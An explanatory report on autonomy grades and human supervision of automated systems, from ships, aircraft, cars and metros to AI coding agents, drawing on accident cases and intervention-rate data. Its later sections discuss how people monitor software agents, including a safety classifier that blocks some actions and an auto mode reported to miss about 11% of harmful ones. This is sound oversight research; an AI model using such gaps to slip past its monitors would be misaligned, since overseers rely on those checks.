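It is also hard to say how often overreliance causes trouble. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that 77% of incidents in a NASA database of aviation safety reports involved overreliance. They also cite an analysis of 143 reports from the same database that attributed less than 3% of situation awareness errors to overreliance. The two figures have different denominators, and the first seems implausibly high for a database covering all kinds of incidents. Neither is a good estimate of how common the problem is in ordinary flying.

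Overreliance is especially dangerous when combined with mode confusion, where a person thinks a machine is working in one way when it is working in another. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. About an hour after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. These estimates don't correct for wind and current, so the errors grew.

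The only signs of the change were a brief alarm and some small letters on the receiver's display. The autopilot went on steering by the estimates as if they were GPS positions. The ship ran aground about a day and a half after leaving port, some 17 miles off course. The officers had plotted its position regularly, but they used the same receiver to do it. The NTSB named their overreliance on the automated bridge as a cause, together with poor training and faults in the design of the equipment and procedures.

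### Having to do what one no longer practises

Skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge points out that someone who has monitored an automatic system for years may have become a beginner again. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than usual.

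The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried about the next generation, who would never have learned to do so. Something similar happened on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet. The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift.

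The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They had little chance to learn it on the job either, because autopilots do nearly all the flying at that height.

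### Losing the picture

A skilled person can still fail without *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

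The Kuala Lumpur metro's Kelana Jaya line normally runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021, after a fault, a member of staff was driving an empty train by hand when it collided in a tunnel with a train carrying 213 passengers. More than 200 people were hurt. The control system on such a line normally keeps trains apart, but a train under manual control may not have that protection. Safety then depends on the driver and the control centre knowing where the trains are and which way they are going. Malaysia's transport ministry attributed the collision to human error, including driving the empty train in the wrong direction.

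The line was graded GoA4, the highest rail grade, but during the accident one of its trains was running closer to GoA0, where a driver relies on sight. Staff on an unattended line have few chances to practise driving this way. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

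Most accidents involve more than one of these mechanisms. Papadimitriou and colleagues, for example, list both Air France 447 and the Royal Majesty as cases of lost situation awareness. Accident reports are also biased, because investigators seldom study cases where a supervisor caught the problem in time. Experiments can correct for this by putting many people in the same situation.

### How long do drivers need?

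The most thoroughly studied takeover is a driver taking control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, covering cars at Level 2 and above. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

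Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one experiment with another:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time allowance instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
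| Looking at something else, hands free, instead of having no other task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and holding a phone or tablet adds about 48 metres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers who may have to take over urgently should not use handheld devices, and suggest a mounted display instead.

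The first row of the table shows that slow takeovers are not always bad. Drivers with more time use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In the experiment with the longest average takeover time, the car counted down for 60 seconds before the driver had to take over. But a very fast takeover may be a panicked swerve.

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and a few people take far longer than the average of 2.72 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver three standard deviations slower than that would need almost all of the ten seconds that UN rules normally allow just to begin steering or braking.

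The averages also leave out people who never responded, as happened in some experiments. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know they cannot be hurt. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or decide how much time is safe.

Giving drivers more time to take over has drawbacks too. In their review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers get more time than they need, but get worse when they get far too much. A driver who gets a request long before there is any visible reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. That seems sensible, although the prediction could be wrong.

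### Does more automation make failures worse?

Takeover times don't show whether people cope worse when the machine had been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues believe that people do cope worse, and they discuss this "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). More automation should improve performance while it works and worsen it when it fails, just as a higher tree falls harder when it is felled.

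Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages or also took on a later stage, such as making the decision. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

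| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, but the evidence that more automation does harm is weaker than the evidence that it helps. It comes from fewer experiments, and several of them found no harm. The correlations are also based on ranks, which don't show how large an effect is, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect a half-second delay or a disaster. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

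The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which is the boundary between EASA's Levels 1A and 1B. Among the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but the individual results suggest that only two experiments contributed to that figure. The pattern is therefore only a promising hypothesis, though if confirmed it would be a good reason to keep people involved in decisions.

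### The nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness improved.

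Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. One disagreement is over what counts as a failure of automation. The automation in the experiment was a computer system that helped crews carry out procedures, but the failure was in a valve in the plant. If the computer was still working, it might have helped the crew deal with the valve.

This objection is only partly convincing. The stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, because the next step required the valve to be closed. Automation often reaches its limits this way, when the computer still works but conditions fall outside its ODD. An experiment that tests only broken computers would miss many real takeovers, such as when a car requests one because the lane markings have disappeared.

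The objection to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness is stronger. They asked operators how important various measurements were to the situation, but as Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The improvement may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant as much as awareness of what was happening there.

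The experiment also had only eight crews, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected, although a later analysis with more scenarios and much greater statistical power found no effect on performance either. Wickens and colleagues also note that the operators felt more out of touch with the process as automation increased. These impressions deserve some weight, but the operators might have felt the same about any unfamiliar system.

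Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found the opposite: operators' situation awareness fell with more automation, although they performed better and had less mental work. So the difference between laboratories and control rooms doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

The arguments about method also bear on how far any single scale can predict what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can predict performance in them from the level of automation. If they are right, autonomy grades would be less useful as a guide to safety. The evidence so far supports the more modest conclusion that a higher degree of automation can make failures harder to handle but does not always do so. Training, displays and the type of failure may matter as much as the degree of automation.

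### Supervising software agents

None of these experiments tested people supervising software agents, so applying the results to that work takes some inference. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* makes the comparison with Bainbridge directly, for office work in which agents do the job while a person monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong.

All these mechanisms could plausibly affect people who supervise AI agents. A programmer who must approve each command an agent runs may approve two hundred harmless ones and be barely reading by the time the agent asks to delete a folder that has no backup. If the agent gets stuck after rewriting forty files, the programmer has to work out what it did before fixing anything. A programmer who has used agents since starting the job may never have learned to find such faults alone. If the agent has one setting in which it asks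 before acting and another in which it doesn't, a user who forgets having changed the setting could expect it to ask when it won't.

Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent about to send a payment can often wait while a person works out what is happening. If the user can take an hour to read the invoice, a handover could be much safer than it is in driving, where seconds matter.

Extra time helps only if someone knows there is a problem. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to correct the ship's course, but they didn't know it was wrong. Similarly, if an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier every month, its user has plenty of time to correct the mistake but no reason to check for it.

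Checking an agent's work carefully can also take as much effort as the agent saves. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. A user who reads every source behind an agent's report may be in the same position. If they read only the report, they can judge whether it looks acceptable but will not catch a convincing mistake.

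### Are intermediate grades unsafe in themselves?

Some divisions of work between people and machines do better than full automation on at least one measure. In an experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this arrangement than when everything was automatic, and they tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. Having a decision to make may have kept them engaged.

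That does not make the middle of a scale safe in general. The 2014 meta-analysis found no degree of automation that gave people the benefits without the drawbacks. The evidence on Level 2 cars is inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers' mental workload at an unsuitable level, while others found it similar to that of ordinary driving.

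Supervision seems unsafe, however well it is designed, when a person with nothing else to do must watch for hours for a rare event that leaves only seconds to respond. Better displays and training can reduce lapses, but they can't make people detect rare events reliably. Bainbridge thought that the response to failures that develop within a few seconds had to be automatic, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

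Most other intermediate arrangements can be made safer. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. A controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot kept the ship on what looked like the right course. A NASA presentation likewise recommends making automation transparent, so that people can understand what it is doing.

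These remedies have limits. Adding false faults to keep operators alert could teach them to distrust the system. Training can't cover a fault that nobody has imagined, although it can teach general ways of solving problems. The remedies also cost money, which the automation may have been meant to save.

An autonomy grade doesn't show whether these measures are in place. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The car's road level was the same either way, because the level describes the driving system, not how people supervise it.

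## What do intervention rates show?

A grade describes what a system's designers or regulators expect people to do, while an intervention rate measures how often people actually step in. The rate is the number of interventions (takeovers, corrections and stops) divided by the system's exposure, which is the amount of work it did, measured in miles, hours, tasks or single actions. A car that needed 12 takeovers in 60,000 miles has a rate of one per 5,000 miles.

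Intervention rates fall when a system improves, but they also fall when the work gets easier or the supervisor stops paying attention.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known intervention rates come from California. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested automated cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they *disengaged*. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement happened when the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies did not have to report other takeovers, such as when a driver took over to park for lunch.

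The lowest rate in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which reports this figure, compares it with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States. But many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and a car can crash without anyone disengaging it first. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call this a construct mismatch because the event that people count is not the ability they want to compare.

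The rates also depended on where a company drove. Companies described where each disengagement happened, but the data did not show what types of road made up the total mileage. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles:

| | City streets | Motorways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 takeovers in 90,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles | 91 in 100,000 miles |
| Company B | 20 takeovers in 10,000 miles | 18 in 90,000 miles | 38 in 100,000 miles |

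Company A's cars need half as many takeovers per mile as the other company's on both types of road. Its overall rate is still more than twice as high, because it does most of its testing in the city, where takeovers are more common. Ranking the companies by overall rate would put them in the wrong order.

The definition also left room for judgement. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver brakes, one company might automatically report a disengagement. Another might rerun the scene in a simulator, find that the car would have missed the cyclist on its own, and leave the disengagement out of its report. A company that wanted a better rate could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

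Even researchers using the reports had to discard much of the data. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) analyses only the four manufacturers that had tested extensively, out of 34 that reported disengagements in the two years to November 2019.

The DMV agreed that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers for rides. The reports could therefore omit a company's most mature driving. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September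 2025, but it didn't have to report disengagements for any miles driven under its deployment permit.

### What California counts now

The DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comments, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. They abolish disengagement reports. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test cars must instead report:

- system failures that made a test driver take over;
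- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or fetch it;
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph;
- miles driven in automated mode.

These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, so in about late August 2026. Companies must also report crashes.

The new reports give more detail on causes and severity. A company must classify the cause of each system failure, for example as software, weather or construction, and must report the failure even if a simulation predicts a harmless outcome. When a car is immobilised, the company must report how many minutes it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

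Hard braking can be detected from the car's own measurements, without anyone having to notice it. However, braking hard is the right response when a child runs into the road, and a car that fails to brake for the child produces no braking event.

The new data won't support a fair ranking either. Companies still have to judge whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. They report mileage by vehicle and type of permit, not by type of road, so Company A would still look worse than Company B.

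### Help from outside the car

A car with nobody in the driver's seat can still get help from a *remote assistant*, who gives it information or advice without driving it. For example, a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van might send a request for help, and the assistant could suggest a path around the van. The automated mode stays on throughout, so this would not have counted as a disengagement. None of California's new reports counts such routine advice either.

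Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports figures that Cruise, a robotaxi company, gave in 2023. Remote assistants were in session for 2–4% of the time the cars were on the road, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Although that share of time is small, one session every four to five miles means that a ten-mile trip would have needed two or more on average. Some of these sessions were precautions, because the cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it.

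Waymo publishes its staffing but not how often its assistants help vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some may have been parked.

With 70 assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so Waymo's fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the assistants would answer one for every three miles the fleet drives if they were always busy, or one for every 28 miles if they were busy a tenth of the time. Staffing figures therefore can't show how often the cars need help.

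Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for their intervention rates in February 2026, and all of them refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that the companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. The disengagement reports make that a reasonable worry, but companies could address much of it by publishing their definitions alongside the figures.

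In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that its cars were making fewer requests per mile than before and resolved the vast majority of them before a person answered. If so, the number of requests greatly overstates the human contribution. A better measure would be the number of answers that changed what the car did, which Markey also asked for.

The companies also give their remote staff different powers. Aurora's staff can only advise its trucks, while Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. One session may therefore involve much more human control than another.

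An intervention can also cause a mistake. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A count of sessions would not distinguish this session from one in which the assistant's advice prevented a crash.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

A correction requires both a mistake and someone who notices it, and supervisors miss things for the reasons in the previous section. Suppose a software agent processes 1,000 invoices a month and gets 50 wrong. Its supervisor catches 40% of the mistakes, so the log shows 20 interventions. The next month, the log shows only 10. There are at least two possible explanations:

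| | Mistakes | Share caught | Interventions in the log | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Next month, if the agent improved | 25 | 40% | 10 | 15 |
| Next month, if the supervisor got worse | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The intervention rate halves in both cases, but undetected mistakes fall by half in one and rise by a third in the other, and the company can't tell from the log alone which has happened.

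One way to find out is to have a second person check the same invoices without seeing the log. Suppose this reviewer finds 25 mistakes in the first month's invoices, and the supervisor had caught 10 of them, or 40%. If the supervisor also caught 40% of all the mistakes, the 20 interventions mean there were about 50 in total (20 ÷ 0.4).

This estimate assumes the two people's chances of spotting a given mistake are independent. If a convincing fake invoice fools both of them, the true total is higher.

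### What a clean record proves

A record with no failures is compatible with a failure rate above zero. If each task has a probability *p* of failing, the probability that *n* independent tasks all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. After 100 tasks it is about 3%, which could be far too high for an agent that makes payments.

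The rule also assumes that the supervisor notices every failure. If the supervisor catches only 40% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tasks with no interventions is about 0.75% (0.3% ÷ 0.4).

California's new rules require 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. If each mile counts as a separate trial, 50,000 miles without a crash would only show that the rate was below about 60 crashes per million miles. Showing that it was below the estimated American average of 4.7 would take about 640,000 miles without a crash, so it makes sense that California also requires a safety case. Severe crashes are rarer still, and Lin and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a difference in their rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

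Real trials are often not independent. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. A long record of driving past working signals would have been little help in predicting how the cars would cope that day. Software agents could also fail together, for example if thousands of copies of one model misread the same new invoice format. A clean record from an older version of the model may not apply to a newer one.

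### How much people supervise software agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This is good evidence that experienced users permit more autonomy, but it doesn't show how carefully they check the finished work.

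The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, because someone who approves each step has less reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures are averages for groups of users, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Nobody knows how many mistakes either group missed.

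Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. They provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone. The number of interruptions per turn is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). These questions are like a robotaxi's requests for remote assistance, and a measure that counts only interruptions would leave them out.

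The median turn, or stretch of uninterrupted work, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. This shows that a few people were leaving the agent to work for longer, but time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because an agent that did the same job twice as fast would appear less autonomous.

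The figures for Anthropic's staff are more informative because they include whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone would not explain the higher success rate. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the measured rate depends on how well it could detect its own mistakes.

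Anthropic also studied nearly a million *tool calls*, which are single uses of a tool, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seem to supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic considers these estimates upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when it did not. But the estimates leave out any checks that customers made later.

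Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the work, so the findings may not apply to law or medicine. The data end in early 2026, and agents have changed quickly since then.

Cursor, another coding tool, has published narrower figures for its Auto-review mode, in which a classifier checks actions that fixed rules don't already cover. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

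These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. Cursor counts cases where the tool interrupts the user, while Anthropic counts cases where the user interrupts the agent. The denominators also differ, which can change the rate greatly. If each turn had a 9% chance of an interruption, a 20-turn chat would have an 85% chance of at least one.

A block rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the classifier allows. Willison points out that auto mode, a similar feature in Claude Code, would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He still considers it better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because they get tired of confirming. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That could mean that nearly all the actions were fine, or that people were clicking without reading.

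### What to record beside the rate

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which sets out what a comparison assumes before anyone draws conclusions from operational data. For an intervention rate, the log should include at least:

- *Task mix*: how many tasks of each type and difficulty the system handled, including those with no intervention.
- *Reason*: whether the person corrected a mistake, took a precaution, changed their mind or answered a request for help.
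- *Severity*: what would probably have happened without the intervention, and whether anyone could have undone it.
- *Chance of noticing*: what the supervisor could see, how much time they had, and what share of mistakes they catch according to an independent check.

Suppose the log for the invoice agent shows that 800 of the 1,000 invoices came from regular suppliers and 200 from new ones. Of the 20 interventions, 14 corrected wrong amounts, two stopped payments to the wrong account, and four happened because the supervisor changed their mind. All 16 real mistakes were on invoices from new suppliers.

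The intervention rate is 2%, but if the supervisor catches 40% of mistakes, the agent made about 40 mistakes, all or nearly all of them on the 200 invoices from new suppliers. That puts its error rate on those invoices close to 20%. The supervisor may also be better at spotting a wrong amount than a wrong account number, so the independent check should measure how often the supervisor catches each.

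## How well has each scale worked?

A scale can be poor even when the machines it grades are safe. Metro trains would be just as safe if nobody had ever graded them. Three tests help to judge the scale itself:

- *Agreement*: do different people give the same system the same grade?
- *Understanding*: do users know what the grade asks of them?
- *Real differences*: does the grade separate systems in use that differ in ways that matter?

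Studies in which several people independently grade the same systems would be the best evidence of whether graders agree, but they are hard to find for any of these scales. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases where two sources happened to grade the same system.

### Metros

The rail grades separate working lines well. *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), a report from the French government's technical service for guided transport, lists 31 metro lines in France, with four at GoA1, 13 at GoA2 and 14 at GoA4. Two of these lines picked at random have a 62% chance of having different grades. The difference also matters, because a GoA2 train needs a driver, while a GoA4 train can run without staff on board.

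Agreement on grades is less certain near the top of the scale. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some GoA4 lines have an attendant on every train, for example to help passengers, and calls this "Attended GoA4". London's Docklands Light Railway also carries attendants, but they close the doors. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says the line "nominally aligns with GoA3" but has the technical capability to run at GoA4. Two lines with similar equipment and staffing can therefore have different grades because of what the attendant does. A GoA4 grade shows only that a line can run without staff on its trains.

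Passengers don't need to understand the grades, because every grade asks the same of them. Whether staff understand them seems to be unstudied.

At the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one GoA4 line. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international association of public transport (UITP), puts the total length of these lines at 2,279 km, which is 11% of the world's metro network and 75% more than three years earlier. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports only 1,686 km for 2023, from a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* gives a more recent figure, "exceeding 2,300 km". That may be too low, because Riyadh's six automated lines opened after UITP's count and total 176 km, according to Railway PRO's *Study*. Adding them to UITP's figure gives about 2,455 km.

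### How much of the metros' safety is due to the track?

Driverless lines have a good safety record. Nuremberg's driverless metro ran for over a decade without an accident, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), and more than 99% of its trains were on time. In France, four people died in metro and suburban rail accidents in 2024, excluding suicides, all of them on lines with drivers.

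Four deaths are too few to show that driverless trains are safer. Driverless (GoA4) lines carried about 35% of the trips on these networks. If every trip were equally dangerous, the chance of all four deaths happening on lines with drivers would be about 18% (0.65⁴). Fasquel also warns that the lines differ too much for a safety ranking to make sense.

All four people died at the platform edge, where doors can keep passengers away from trains. French operators recorded 4,280 intrusions onto the track on lines without platform doors and 79 on lines with them. The gap is very large, though these are raw counts rather than rates. The doors protect passengers whether or not the train has a driver. Nearly 80% of stations on fully automated lines had them, according to a 2018 conference paper listed by Taylor & Francis. A fairer test of automation would compare driverless lines with driver-operated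 lines that have the same doors.

Platform doors can also be dangerous. In January 2022, a platform door on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 trapped a passenger, and a train hit and killed her. The summary in OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes the accident to "a malfunction or operational error", without specifying whether a machine or a person failed.

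Driverless lines also have failures that hurt nobody. A fault involving the guidance system closed one of Rennes's two lines from January to June 2024. In Toulouse, more than 1,000 people had to evacuate eight trains after a train missed a station and a passenger pulled an evacuation handle.

Driverless trains can run without a closed track. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* notes that the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless freight trains 2.4 km long on its regular network in Australia. But a remote freight line has no passengers and few people near the track. The metro record is therefore good evidence for automation on a closed track but weak evidence for automation on busy main lines.

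### Ships

The four degrees of 2018 fail the agreement test on ships with an ordinary crew, the most common kind. Crossley (May 2026) wrote in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, for the marine insurer West, that some declarations now ask for a vessel's "degree of autonomy" and that this was causing uncertainty about conventional ships.

Read literally, IMO's Degree 1 describes almost any modern ship with an autopilot and engine alarms. Crossley advises writing "Not applicable" for conventional ships, because IMO never meant the degrees to classify them. One officer might therefore write "1" and another "Not applicable" for the same ship. An insurer who receives a "1" can't tell whether it refers to an experimental vessel or an ordinary bulk carrier.

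Some reporters still use the degrees too. Ten days after IMO adopted the new Code, Morgan (2026) wrote in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, on a shipping news site, that it "covers four degrees of autonomy". The adopted text contains no degrees, so a shipowner who believed the article might search it in vain for the Degree 3 requirements.

Rival scales add to the confusion. The National Academies describe a British industry code with levels of control from 0 to 5. A crewless ship that someone steers continuously by radio is Level 1 on that scale but Degree 3 on IMO's four-degree scale. Both grades are correct, because the British scale is based on who makes the decisions, while IMO's also takes into account where the people are.

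None of this shows that the degrees failed at their original job of sorting legislation. The modes of operation that replaced them took effect with the Code only in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether two governments would use them to describe the same ship in the same way.

### Aircraft

Nobody appears to have gained approval for a system under EASA's AI levels. In October 2024 the agency's AI programme manager said that its framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA had already written in its AI roadmap that certification projects were using its first two concept papers, but its September 2026 overview of its AI work names no approved system.

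That month, developers were still demonstrating products at an EASA conference. One product, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information and compare options. Its maker told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". It would probably be classed as Level 1B.

No systems have been approved, so it isn't yet possible to test whether the levels reflect real differences. Graders may disagree because the boundary between Levels 1 and 2A is unclear. The FAA's categories and the JARUS levels for drones also lack published evidence on any of the three tests.

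### Unmanned systems

ALFUS, the three-axis framework from NIST, describes a system's work in more detail than any other scale here, but that detail doesn't seem to have spread far. When the National Academies looked at unmanned systems for the US Coast Guard in 2020, they presented ALFUS as four modes (remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous) and left out the scores for mission and environment.

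Under those four modes, the drone that photographs a wheat field on its own is fully autonomous, while the drone that inspects a power line with an operator's help is semi-autonomous. The modes leave out that the second drone works in a much harder place, which ALFUS was meant to capture. One report can't show how everyone used the framework, but this one suggests that even expert readers preferred the simple part.

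The full version of ALFUS takes a lot of work. The simplified power-line example needed 12 measurements, and the scores apply to a mission as well as a machine, so a drone that does ten kinds of job would need ten assessments, or 120 measurements. The assessors would also have to agree beforehand on how to weight them. A few questions about a car's design are enough to find its level. There seem to be no published figures on how long a real ALFUS assessment took or whether two teams reached similar scores.

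### Surgical robots

The best count of deployed systems by grade comes from surgery. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched three US device databases for robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with new clearances. They screened 37,981 records, found 49 different robots, and graded each by its most autonomous function on a scale adapted from the one by Yang and colleagues:

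| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | None |

Two of these robots chosen at random would have only a 26% chance of being at different levels, so the level would not help a hospital with most purchases. Level 1 includes both robots that only filter out a surgeon's tremor and robots that physically restrict where the tool can go, a difference a surgeon would notice immediately.

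A scale can still be sound when most robots fall into one level. Surgeons may directly control most robots, in which case the scale is useful for identifying the few exceptions. Six of the seven robots above Level 1 had clinical test data, compared with 31% of those at Level 1. Seven robots are too few to prove much, but the step from Level 1 to Level 2 may mark a difference in how makers test their products.

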